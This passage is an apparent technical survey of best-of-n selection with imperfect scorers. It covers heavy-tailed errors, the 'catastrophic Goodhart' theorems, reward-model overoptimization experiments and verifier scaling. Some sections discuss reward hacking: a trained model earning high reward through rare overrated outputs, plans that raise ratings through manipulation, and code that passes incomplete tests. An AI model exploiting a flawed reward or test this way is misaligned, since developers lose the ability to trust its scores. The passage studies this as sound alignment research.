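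Precision can also vary with the kind of candidate. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six reward models to score language models' answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had a larger variance. Wrong answers can therefore rank highest when n is large.

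Both cases are mixtures of a few error sizes. A mixture of normal errors is strictly light-tailed if their spread has an upper limit, although it can look heavy-tailed over the range that matters. If the spread has no upper limit, the mixture can have a true power-law tail.

Ratios easily produce power-law tails. Suppose the company ranks scripts by problems solved per minute of staff time, and some estimates of staff time are close to zero. For a positive denominator D, 1/D exceeds x when D is below 1/x. If D is about equally likely to take any value near zero, the chance of this is proportional to 1/x, so α = 1 and the expected overestimate is infinite. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables, which has a Cauchy distribution, also has a tail with α = 1. By Pruszczyk and Schehr's calculation, its typical largest value among n candidates is n/π, or about 32 for a hundred candidates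 and 318,000 for a million. Dividing a measured gain by its own estimated standard error is safer, unless that estimate uses very little data. With four normally distributed measurements per candidate, the resulting statistic has a power-law tail with α = 3.

Errors that multiply lead to the lognormal distribution. The company might estimate a script's yearly saving by multiplying the number of contacts, the share solved, the cost of each contact, and so on. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and sums of many independent terms tend towards the normal distribution. Ten factors, each typically wrong by about a third in either direction, give a combined error close to the lognormal in the table. For most scripts the estimate will be off by a factor of less than three, but the largest error among a million scripts will typically be a factor of more than a hundred.

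The scorer may also fail on rare inputs. Suppose it scores one script in a thousand 20 points too high, as the trial does for the script that sends customers in circles, and works normally on the rest. The chance that at least one candidate triggers the failure is 10% with 100 candidates, 63% with 1,000 and almost 100% with 10,000. The expected overestimate stays close to the normal prediction while n is small, then rises sharply towards 20 points as n passes a thousand. A check of 100 scored scripts would miss the problem nine times in ten.

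### Scores with a maximum

The larger figures in the table cannot occur when the score is a percentage. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the power law predicts an overestimate of 64 points for 10,000 candidates, but a script that solves 60% of problems can be overrated by at most 40. Capping scores is therefore a possible remedy because a maximum score eventually stops the growth, but the overestimate may already be large by then. If a cap cut off the power-law errors at 50 standard deviations, the typical largest error would not reach it until there were about 90,000 candidates, and until then the overestimate would grow much as it would without a cap.

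When errors have a ceiling, the largest error approaches it faster as candidates are added if more errors fall just below it. For n candidates with errors uniform between 0 and 1, the expected gap between the largest error and the ceiling is 1/(n + 1), or just under 0.01 with a hundred candidates. In Hansen's example, an error exceeds x with probability (1 − x)³, so fewer errors fall near the ceiling. There, the expected gap is still 0.19 with a hundred candidates and 0.04 with ten thousand.

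On many real scores, unlike in these examples, some candidates reach the exact maximum. If a scorer gives marks out of ten and 2% of candidates receive a ten, about 20 of a thousand candidates will tie for first place, as will about 20,000 of a million. The winner then depends on the tie-breaking rule. If that rule is random, the winner's expected overestimate is ten minus the tied group's average true value. Once some candidates have received a ten, generating more does not change this expected overestimate.

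A cap also makes the error depend on the true value. A script that solves 95% of problems can be overrated by at most 5 points, while one that solves 45% can be overrated by up to 55. Among the scripts that score 100%, the worst have the largest errors. The cap therefore violates the baseline assumption that error and true value are independent, even if they were independent before it was applied.

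### Slow convergence at moderate n

The three families describe the limit as n grows, and real candidate counts may be far from it. The normal distribution is the best-known example of slow convergence to this limit. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) quotes Fisher and Tippett's warning about its "extreme slowness". Hansen drew ten million sets of 100 and of 1,000 values from each of three distributions. The simulated maxima from the normal distribution visibly differed from the Gumbel prediction, while those from a power law and from a distribution with a ceiling matched their predictions well.

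The Gumbel limit treats the tail near the maximum as exponential, but a normal tail keeps getting steeper, even within the range where the maximum is likely to fall. This steepening matters less as n grows, but only gradually. *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes* (Lei, Ma and Tian, 2025) cites a 1979 proof by Hall that, even with the best choice of shift and scale, the largest gap between the true and limiting probabilities shrinks only like 1/ln n. Halving the gap therefore requires squaring the number of candidates. With the usual shift and scale, the limit gives a 36.8% chance that the maximum falls below the shift value. The exact chance is 40.6% for a hundred draws and still 39.1% for a million.

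The largest of a finite number of normal errors behaves a little as if the errors had a distant upper bound. *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019) recounts Fisher and Tippett's finding that a Weibull-type shape fits these maxima better than the Gumbel limit does. Lognormal maxima differ from the Gumbel limit in the opposite direction and resemble those of a power law. The expected lognormal maximum, before subtracting the mean, grows 3.7-fold between 100 and 10,000 draws, as it would for a power law with α = 3.6. It grows only 2.7-fold between 10,000 and 1,000,000 draws, which corresponds to α = 4.6.

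The speed of convergence depends on the distribution. Exponential maxima reach the Gumbel shape very quickly, but for related distributions with steeper or flatter tails even a million draws may not be enough, according to *Metastatistics of Extreme Values and its Application in Hydrology* (2012). Pure power laws also converge quickly, as the 0.1% accuracy of the formula for α = 3 shows. If errors follow a power law only beyond some point, however, the winner's error will not show power-law growth until n is large enough for it to pass that point.

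For a few dozen or a few hundred candidates, the shape of the actual error distribution is therefore a better guide to the overestimate than the family it belongs to. Yano and colleagues found that their normal approximation was still off by 3 to 4% on average at n = 32, and they did not apply their rule for stopping a search early before that point. The integral for m_n avoids the approximation and works for any continuous error distribution with a finite mean if φ and Φ are replaced with that distribution's density and cumulative probability.

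Extrapolating to a much larger search is harder. In the table, the lognormal and the power law both give an expected largest error of 5.5 standard deviations for a hundred candidates, but for a million candidates the lognormal gives 61 and the power law gives 155. If the company had checked its scores on only a hundred scripts, it would have little basis for choosing between the two forecasts.

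## When the winner's true value stops rising or collapses

When scripts differ in quality, the winner depends on both quality and error. The winner's true value keeps rising with n if the errors are normally distributed, but heavy-tailed errors can make up nearly all of the winning score. In that case, the winner's true value rises to a peak and then falls back to that of a random candidate, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The name refers to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

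### From a threshold to the best of n

Kwa and colleagues' theorems describe how E[V | S ≥ t], the expected true value of a candidate chosen at random from those scoring at least t, changes as the threshold t rises. Setting t so that an average of one in n candidates passes allows a comparison with picking the best of n.

If the second-highest of n scores is t, all we know about the winner is that it scored at least t, so its expected true value is E[V | S ≥ t]. Averaging this over the distribution of the runner-up's score gives exactly the expected true value of the best of n. If scores have no upper limit, the runner-up's score grows indefinitely with n, so the winner's expected true value approaches the same limit as it would under an ever higher threshold.

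### Two opposite limits

The pessimistic result, Theorem 5 in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, has four assumptions:

- The error X and the true value V are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, the condition behind the single big jump.
- The tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t. Precisely, for some p > 1, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows.

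Then E[V | S ≥ t] approaches E[V]. The candidates with the highest scores are, on average, no better than a random draw.

The optimistic result, Theorem 6, also assumes independence and a finite mean for V. If V has no upper limit and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows, then E[V | S ≥ t] grows without limit, whatever the shape of V's tail. Normal errors meet the condition on X. Fewer than 1% of the errors above 4 standard deviations are also above 5, and the percentage keeps falling at higher thresholds.

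Theorem 6 follows from comparing candidates whose true value is below any level c with those above c + 1. To pass the threshold t, the worse group needs errors at least one unit larger than the better group does. As t rises, errors that large become vanishingly rare compared with those the better group needs, so eventually almost none of the candidates that pass are below c. Because c can be any number, the expected true value of those that pass grows without limit.

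Exponential errors don't meet the conditions of either theorem, because they are not subexponential and the ratio in Theorem 6 stays at 0.37 (for a mean of 1) however high the threshold is.

### How large errors crowd out true value

A candidate with true value v passes the threshold if its error exceeds t − v. Compared with a candidate whose true value is zero, its relative chance of passing is

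Q(v) = P(X > t − v) / P(X > t).

If Q were 1 for every v, good and bad candidates would pass the threshold equally often, and those that passed would be a random sample. With standard normal errors and a threshold of 5, a candidate one unit better than average is 110 times as likely to pass as an average one. With power-law errors (α = 3) and a similarly extreme threshold of 100, the same candidate is only 3% more likely to pass.

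Kwa and colleagues prove Theorem 5 by dividing the possible true values into four regions. The boundaries depend on a distance h that grows with t, but so slowly that an error above t is almost as likely as one above t − h. In their illustration, t is 25 and h is 4.

- Below −h there are few candidates, and these need even larger errors than the rest, so the region contributes almost nothing.
- Between −h and h, where nearly all candidates lie, Q is close to 1. Selection barely changes the distribution of true values here.
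- Between h and t − h, a candidate passes only if its true value and its error are both fairly large. A single big jump is much more likely than two medium ones. The chance of this combination is so small that it stays negligible even after multiplying by a true value as high as t.
- Above t − h, true value clears the threshold almost unaided. Each such candidate adds a true value of about t to the total, but the fourth assumption makes these candidates rarer than large errors by more than a factor of t.

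Only the second region matters in the limit, and its average true value approaches E[V].

Kwa and colleagues prove a separate theorem about training. Developers who train a model to earn reward often penalize its KL divergence, a measure of how far its outputs have moved from those of the original model. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some models achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, by occasionally producing an enormously overrated output. If true value is light-tailed, these models are hardly better than the original. The theorem does not show that training will find such models.

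### Normal, exponential and power-law errors

The table gives the winner's expected true value when V is standard normal. The normal and exponential errors have a standard deviation of 1. The power-law errors are the same as before, with a standard deviation of 0.87.

| Candidates n | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
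| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Exponential errors are the boundary case. To score above the threshold t, a candidate with true value v needs an error above t − v, which has probability e^(−(t − v)) = e^v × e^(−t). The factor e^v doesn't depend on t, so once the threshold is high, raising it further doesn't favour good candidates any more strongly. Multiplying the standard normal density by e^v shifts it one unit to the right, because −v²/2 + v equals −(v − 1)²/2 plus a constant. The winner's true value therefore levels off at 1, and adding candidates beyond the first hundred only inflates the score. In general, the true value levels off at the variance of V divided by the mean of the exponential error, so more accurate scoring raises the limit.

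For the power law, Q(v) = (1 − v/t)^(−α), which is about 1 + αv/t when t is large. Averaging v·Q(v) over all candidates, with V centred on zero, gives

E[V | S ≥ t] ≈ α·Var(V)/t.

With α = 3 and a threshold of 100, this is 0.03. The winner's true value peaks at about 1.2 with around twenty candidates. For the company, where one standard deviation is 2 percentage points, the best-scoring of twenty scripts would really solve about 62.4% of problems, and the best-scoring of ten thousand only 60.3%. The winner's score would keep rising throughout, so the company could never tell from the scores alone that it had compared too many scripts.

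### When true values are heavy-tailed too

Suppose V also follows a power law, with tail index a, while the errors X have index α. A very high score usually comes from a single very large value of either V or X. If a is smaller than α, true value has the heavier tail, and the large value is nearly always V. If α − a is more than 1, Theorem 5 applies with V and X swapped, so the winner's error returns to its average.

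If α is smaller than a, the jump is nearly always an error, but the winner's average true value may still keep growing. The chance that the jump was in V falls in proportion to t^(−(a − α)), but a candidate with such a jump is worth at least about t. The product of that chance and t grows with t unless a exceeds α by at least 1, which is why Theorem 5 needs p > 1.

When a = 3.5, α = 3 and both distributions start at 1, about one in 11 candidates that score above 100 is truly exceptional, and the group's average true value is about 14. Above 1,000, only about one in 33 is exceptional, but the average is about 44. A larger search still raises the average true value, although the typical winner is almost worthless. That may suit an investor who can repeat the search many times, but not a company that will adopt a single script.

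Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n selection with up to 65,536 candidates, giving the true values twice the standard deviation of the errors. With normal errors, the winner's true value kept rising across the whole range. They then tested three heavier-tailed error distributions, one lognormal and two power-law, pairing each with both normal and power-law true values. In five of these six combinations, the winner's true value began to fall at around 100 to 1,000 candidates, and in the sixth it peaked much later. When the errors had a tail index of 1/2, selection never noticeably improved on a random pick.

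### An evaluator that breaks once in 10,000 candidates

A collapse doesn't require a heavy tail in the strict sense. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 breaks the evaluator, perhaps by triggering a bug that returns the maximum score. These candidates outscore all the others and tie with one another, and their true value averages zero, like that of the whole population. For the rest, σ_V and σ_X are both 1. The winner is an ordinary candidate only if none of the n breaks the evaluator, so its expected true value is 0.9999^n times the normal result:

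| Candidates n | Chance that none breaks the evaluator | Winner's true value if no candidate could | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 1.77 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 2.29 | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 3.10 | about 0 |

The winner's true value peaks at about 900 candidates, when the chance that the pool contains a breaker is still only 9%. By then, each extra candidate improves the best ordinary winner so little that a one-in-10,000 risk of losing the whole gain outweighs the improvement. Someone who tracked the winner's true value while increasing n from 10 to 1,000 would see steady improvement and little sign of the collapse at 100,000.

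The outcome beyond that point depends on how the evaluator fails. If the bug adds a large fixed bonus instead of returning the maximum score, the breakers are still ranked against one another by their ordinary scores. The winner's true value falls to about 0.65 near 30,000 candidates, then recovers to 1.77 at a million, when the pool contains about a hundred breakers and the best-scoring of them wins. These errors satisfy Theorem 6, so the winner's true value eventually grows without limit, but a chooser limited to 30,000 candidates would not benefit.

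### An earlier theorem about outliers

The statistician A. P. Dawid published the core of the pessimistic result in 1973, in a short paper on posterior expectations for large observations. He considered a quantity with a known prior distribution that someone measures once with error, as the company measures V and gets S. Dawid gave conditions under which the measurement loses its influence on the estimate as it becomes more extreme, so that the estimate returns to what it was before the measurement.

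Later work generalized this as conflict resolution. When a measurement contradicts the prior, the conflict is usually resolved in favour of the source with the lightest tail, according to *Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015). Normal distributions instead produce a compromise that neither source supports. For example, a prior centred at 0 and an equally precise measurement of 10 give an estimate of 5. In *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, O'Hagan and Pericchi review proofs for models with one or many parameters, but note that these fall far short of covering the complicated models that statisticians routinely use.

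These statisticians consider the effect desirable because someone who models errors as heavy-tailed will automatically disregard a wild measurement. The company instead ranks scripts by raw score, so it adopts the script whose measurement a careful analyst would be most inclined to ignore.

### Useless selection and harmful selection

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between score and true value among candidates that have already passed a strict cut-off. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation falls to about zero, making further selection useless, and strong if it becomes negative, making further selection harmful.

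In the first case, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponential. If the errors average 0.1, the expected true value reaches 0.90 when the chooser keeps the top 10%. Being more selective does not change this value, and the correlation among the remaining candidates is zero. If the errors average 1, the expected true value levels off at 0.58, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from a random pick.

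With normal errors, the correlation between score and true value also approaches zero, but very slowly. At a reliability of 0.5, it is 0.71 among all candidates, 0.30 among the top 1% and 0.19 among the top millionth. The expected true value still keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this combination benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. A low correlation among the leading candidates is therefore poor evidence that selection has stopped working. The correlation falls partly because their scores are close together.

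Power-law errors can make the correlation between score and true value negative among candidates that pass a cut-off, because a worse candidate needs a larger error to pass. Suppose true values lie between 0 and 1, α is 3 and the cut-off is a score of 2. A candidate worth 0 needs an error of at least 2, and errors above 2 average 3, so its score averages 3 if it passes. A candidate worth 1 needs an error of at least 1, and errors above 1 average 1.5, so its score averages 2.5 if it passes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation can reach about −0.5.

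Under one rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, keeping fewer than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive when score and true value have a correlation of 0.9. This threshold is too strict because the calculation behind it takes the variance of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 to be 1 instead of 1/12. With the correct variance and α = 3, the expected true value peaks when the chooser keeps roughly the top 12%. That is still a modest degree of selection, given that most people would consider a score with a 0.9 correlation excellent.

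How heavy the tails are relative to each other also affects when the expected true value starts to fall. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave true values a power-law tail with index 6 and very small errors one with index 2.5, the decline began only at about the top four-millionth. In their numerical results for lognormal errors and a bounded true value, the expected true value rises, falls and then rises above its first peak, though they warn that the computation may be unreliable. Theorem 5 covers this case, so any second rise must eventually reverse.

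### When the error depends on the true value

As long as error and true value are independent, selection can't do worse on average than a random pick. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical companion to the forum post that introduced the theorems, gives the proof. If the error is fixed at some value x, a candidate passes the threshold t only when its true value V is at least t − x, and the average of V above any cut-off is at least its overall average. Since this holds for every x, it also holds after averaging over all of them.

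When error depends on true value, the result can be arbitrarily bad, even if scores are unbiased at every level of true value. The companion post constructs an example in which error grows sharply as candidates get worse. In a version that is easy to calculate, true value V is standard normal, and candidates of average quality or better get perfectly accurate scores. A worse candidate, with true value v, gets an error of plus or minus e^(v²), with equal chances. Scores above 100 then come almost entirely from candidates more than 2.15 standard deviations below average, and scores above a million from candidates more than 3.7 below. About one candidate in 127 scores above 100, so a search of a few hundred would usually select one of the worst.

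The errors in that example grow enormously, which a careful check might reveal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's Theorem 6 (unrelated to the Theorem 6 above) describes a case where the errors have mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value, so someone who checked only the mean and variance at each level would find nothing wrong. Only the tail index changes, from 4 for the best candidates towards 3 for the worst, but the expected true value still falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

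True value can also stop rising when errors have light tails. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues give an example where true value follows a standard normal distribution. Candidates with true values between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a variance of 4, and all others get perfectly accurate scores. If every candidate had that normal error, true value would grow without limit, averaging 1.3 for scores above 6 and 4.0 for scores above 20. But with accurate scores, excellent candidates can't benefit from a lucky error, so mediocre candidates fill the top of the ranking. The paper gives the limit of the expected true value as 0. It is actually 1, because the better mediocre candidates need a smaller error to reach a high score. The average is 0.41 for scores above 6 and 0.77 for scores above 20. The paper's conclusion still holds, since making the best candidates' scores more accurate puts a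 low ceiling on what selection can achieve.

Majka and El-Mhamdi study two specific forms of dependence. In the first, V and X are jointly normal with covariance c, and

E[V | S ≥ t] ≈ t · (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c).

They assume that V has the larger variance, which makes the numerator positive, so the winner's true value keeps rising for any possible c. Without this assumption, stronger selection can make the winner worse. For example, if V has a variance of 1, X has a variance of 4 and c is −1.5, the factor is −0.25. But score and true value are then negatively correlated among ordinary candidates too, so a small sample would expose the problem.

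Their second case has heavy-tailed errors that tend to be larger for worse candidates, with true values that average 1 and can't fall below 0. As the selection threshold rises, the expected true value of the selected candidates falls towards 0. Majka and El-Mhamdi stress that it falls faster when the errors have a *lighter* tail. This is because they measure selection by the threshold, and a lighter tail makes any given threshold harder to reach. If the chooser instead keeps the top thousandth of candidates, their average true value is about 0.001 whatever the tail index.

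El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate one way dependence might arise in practice. A recommendation algorithm adapts to a user's responses, while the user's tastes drift towards what the algorithm recommends. The developer's test underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, test score and true performance correlated at 0.8, but the version with the highest test score had a true performance of 986, while the best version reached 56,539. The simulation is deliberately simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present it as compelling evidence about real recommenders.

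### Objections to the theorems

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa first presented the argument in a 2023 forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*. One of the two main objections readers raised in the discussion was that "catastrophic" is the wrong word. A commenter wrote that performing no better than a random candidate "isn't very bad" because "it's where we started from". An AI company might even take the theorem as reassurance that optimizing a flawed measure does no harm at worst.

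According to the reply, the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing an earlier skill when it learns a new one, and doesn't refer to a global catastrophe. Another point in the reply was that a random outcome can be very bad. A method for aligning a model (making it behave as its developers intend) has failed if it produces no more true value than the untreated model. If a very capable system chose its actions at random, the result might be disastrous.

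The harm at the limit therefore depends on how good the generator's average candidate is. The company's average script solves 60% of problems, so in a collapse the company would lose the expected improvement and the money it spent on the search. If a model proposes changes to a hospital's dosing software, an average proposal might be dangerous, and a high score would make the hospital more likely to adopt it.

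The other objection was that independence is implausible. A measure usually works in the ordinary situations for which people chose it and fails elsewhere for systematic reasons, so its errors don't resemble random noise added to true value. One commenter observed that smiling faces indicate happy people, but not in a world with more lifelike replicas than people. Similarly, an expert's rating of a research proposal is informative unless the proposal contains extremely skilful manipulation.

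Thomas and Kwa agreed that the assumption is strong. Kwa defended it as a toy model, since some features of a plan make it better, while others, such as sophisticated wording or an optimistic tone, only raise its rating. Thomas expected similar results to hold under much weaker assumptions. However, the counterexample with accurately scored excellent candidates, from the same discussion, shows that the optimistic theorem can fail if we assume only that scores are unbiased and errors are light-tailed.

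Light-tailed errors are therefore not enough to justify a very large search. The chooser also needs some reason to think that the errors don't raise bad candidates' scores more than others', or good candidates' scores less. Other researchers have observed quality declining under heavy optimization. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to dependence between error and true value, because their own measurements suggest that current reward models are mostly light-tailed.

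## Experiments that pick the best of many AI outputs

Testing best-of-n selection requires the true value of thousands of outputs, and having people judge that many is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the true values. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then picked the answer with the highest proxy score out of n and looked up its gold score.

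As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. A simple curve described it well:

gold score = a·d − b·d², where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

The average answer has a gold score of zero, and a and b are constants for each proxy. The expression under the root is the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. For n between 10 and 60,000, √2·d is within 10% of m_n, so the first term is essentially the steady growth expected from normally distributed errors. The second term is an extra loss that grows roughly like ln n. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

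They chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. This extrapolation is smaller than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, because d rises only from 2.43 to 3.16. The gold score also declines gradually after its peak. If it peaked at n = 1,000, it would still be at 91% of its peak at n = 60,000 and would fall to zero only at about 50 billion candidates.

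Larger proxies and more training comparisons both raised the gold score. A larger answer-writing model gained less from selection, but the gap between proxy and gold scores stayed almost the same, which suggests that the overestimate depended mostly on the scorer. Because the gold model is a stand-in for people, the experiment leaves out any difference between its scores and what people want.

### Programs that pass incomplete tests

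Computer code allows a more direct check. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had language models write programs until one passed the tests in HumanEval, a standard benchmark. They then ran the accepted programs on a much more thorough set of hidden tests. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list. It passed the standard tests, which used only whole numbers, but failed on decimals because it converted them to integers.

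Repeated sampling cannot raise accuracy above the share of passing programs that are correct. This share was lower for weaker models. For many of them, it was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, so even unlimited attempts could not have raised their accuracy to that level.

Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if attempts cost nothing. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero. For some models, such as Code Llama, the share of wrong programs rose much more slowly, and with low penalties the best limit was much higher.

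The share of accepted programs that are wrong rises with the number of attempts, even though the attempts are independent, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that on 80 easy tasks half of all attempts pass and 99% of those are correct, while on 20 hard tasks 2% of attempts pass and only 30% of those are correct. With one attempt per task, almost every accepted program comes from an easy task, and 1.7% of accepted programs are wrong. With up to 100 attempts, the model also gets a program accepted on 17 of the hard tasks, and the share that are wrong rises to 13%. With a penalty of 4 for each wrong program, the total value peaks at six attempts and falls by more than half by 100.

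### Later results on imperfect scorers

More recent studies tie the effect of a larger n more closely to the quality of the scorer. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and extended the scaling law to include the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. Their formula accounts for 97 to 99% of the variation in the results.

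*ROC-n-reroll* (2026) proves that accuracy on a given problem depends on the exact shape of the verifier's ROC curve. For every cut-off score, this curve gives the share of correct answers and the share of wrong answers that score above it. As n grows, only the strictest cut-offs matter. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, and a very strict cut-off admits 1% of the correct answers and 0.5% of the wrong ones. Then only a third of the admitted answers are correct, however well the verifier separates correct from wrong answers at lower cut-offs.

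*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that verifier-guided search beats plain repeated sampling when samples are few, but falls behind as the number of samples grows. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, however, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) obtained sustained gains by having a model both generate more answers and check them more thoroughly, which lifted Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro above OpenAI's o1-Preview on reasoning tasks. Extra checking makes the scores more accurate as the search grows, whereas the declines above occurred with a fixed scorer.

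### Measuring the tails of reward models

The tail of the error is decisive in the theorems on catastrophic Goodhart, so it would help to measure that tail in advance. A common tool is the probability plot, which plots the sorted scores against the values expected from a reference distribution. The points form a straight line if the scores follow the reference distribution, and the right-hand end bends upwards if very high scores are more common than in that distribution.

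The Hill estimator measures the tail index from the largest scores. It divides each of the k largest scores by the (k+1)th largest and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. For a power law, the average is close to 1/α, so a result of 0.33 indicates a tail index of about 3. The standard error is roughly the estimate divided by √k, or 10% of the estimate when k = 100. Analysts repeat the calculation for many values of k and look for a range where the result is stable. Reward model scores pose a problem for this method because their zero point is arbitrary, and adding a constant to every score changes the ratios.

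Kwa and colleagues applied both tools to two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2.

| Scorer and texts | Probability plots | Hill estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, random tokens | close to normal | not reported |
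| Starling, random tokens | heavier than normal, with one outlier | about 0.20 in places, but fluctuating |
| Starling, Llama 2 texts | close to normal | never settles |

A stable value of 0.20 would mean a tail index of 5. Kwa and colleagues consider the random-token result ambiguous and give more weight to the Llama 2 texts, which resemble what a reward model would score in practice. They conclude that the rewards are probably light-tailed. This is indirect evidence that the errors are light-tailed, because heavy-tailed true values and errors could cancel out, though that would be unusual.

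Ordinary samples also provide little information about the extreme tail. If 16,000 texts contain no example of some scoring failure, its true rate could still be as high as one in 5,300, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a search through a million texts would turn up about 190 examples. Estimating the tail from the sample assumes that the scorer behaves the same way above the highest observed score, and a rare failure would violate that assumption.

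Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring texts directly, by repeatedly changing tokens to raise the reward. The highest-scoring text they found was so unnatural that Llama 2 would write it about once in 10^582 attempts, and a model that wrote it 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03. But there are more than 10^2000 possible texts of that length, so the search could easily have missed some with much higher rewards.

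### Competition between correct and wrong answers

When a question has a right answer, best-of-n selection picks a correct answer only if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano and colleagues analyse selection by comparing these two top scores. If a fraction p of the n answers is correct, the first is the highest of about np scores and the second is the highest of about n(1 − p).

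With two candidates, selection makes a difference only if one is correct and the other wrong. Accuracy therefore improves on a single answer if a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. With very many candidates, the outcome depends on which kind of answer has the higher extreme scores. Combining the two conditions gives four patterns:

| Usual winner of a random pair | Higher extreme scores | Accuracy as n grows |
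|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Correct answers | rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answer | Correct answers | falls at first, then rises towards 100% |
| Correct answer | Wrong answers | rises at first, then falls towards zero |
| Wrong answer | Wrong answers | falls towards zero |

If both kinds of score are normal, the kind with the higher mean usually wins a random pair, and the kind with the larger standard deviation has the higher extremes. Accuracy rises and then falls if correct answers have the higher mean (μ_c > μ_w) but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation (σ_w > σ_c). To estimate where it turns, Yano and colleagues approximate each top score by its mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. Setting the two equal gives √(2 ln n) = (μ_c − μ_w)/(σ_w − σ_c), and hence

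n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

The exponential makes n* very sensitive to its inputs. When the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations differ by 0.4, n* is about 23. Reducing the difference in standard deviations to 0.25 raises n* to about 3,000.

The formula gives only the rough scale of the best n. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and their scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4. Accuracy then peaks at about 67% with eight candidates. It falls to 64% at n* = 23, to the 50% of a single answer at a little over 200, and to 18% at 10,000.

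Even when selection almost always picks a correct answer given enough candidates, the error rate can fall slowly as candidates are added. If 5% of answers are correct, a perfect checker finds none among 100 candidates only 0.6% of the time, and each further candidate cuts this failure rate by 5%. With an imperfect scorer and normally distributed scores, the error rate instead falls roughly as a power of n, the number of candidates. If the standard deviation of scores is 20% larger for correct answers than for wrong ones, the main factor in the error formula shrinks by 64% for every tenfold increase in n.

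### How often accuracy turned down

Yano and colleagues measured accuracy at each n by repeatedly drawing n answers from the 10,000 they had for each pairing of a problem and a language model. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers the larger variance, which are the conditions for accuracy to rise and then fall as n grows. The turning point, n*, is often too large to reach in practice, though not always. For the reward model RAMO on grade-school mathematics, the average means and variances give an n* of about 22. For an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scoring Pythia-12B's answers to harder problems, the two standard deviations are so close that the formula gives an astronomically large n*.

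Normal distributions also fit the scores only roughly. For wrong answers scored by that Skywork model, the normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test on only 9% of problems, while a skewed version passed on 41%. In several data sets, the wrong answers' scores spread further downwards than upwards. Part of their larger variance therefore comes from answers that score too low to be selected, so n* may come out too small.

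Yano and colleagues turned the formula into an early-stopping rule that can be used without knowing which answers are correct. During sampling, a program fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far and treats the one with the higher mean as the distribution of correct answers' scores. It stops sampling when there are at least 32 answers, the lower-mean distribution has the larger spread, and the estimated n* is no higher than the current number of answers. It then returns the highest-scoring answer.

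The table gives accuracy in per cent for four reward models. "Declining problems" are those on which extra sampling eventually did harm.

| Reward model | All problems, 8,192 answers | Same, with stopping | Declining problems, peak | Declining problems, 8,192 answers | Same, with stopping | Sampling saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen 1.7B | 37.3 | 37.3 | 16.3 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 28% |
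| Skywork-Qwen 4B | 37.5 | 37.6 | 26.1 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 21% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 39.5 | 39.4 | 16.2 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 28% |
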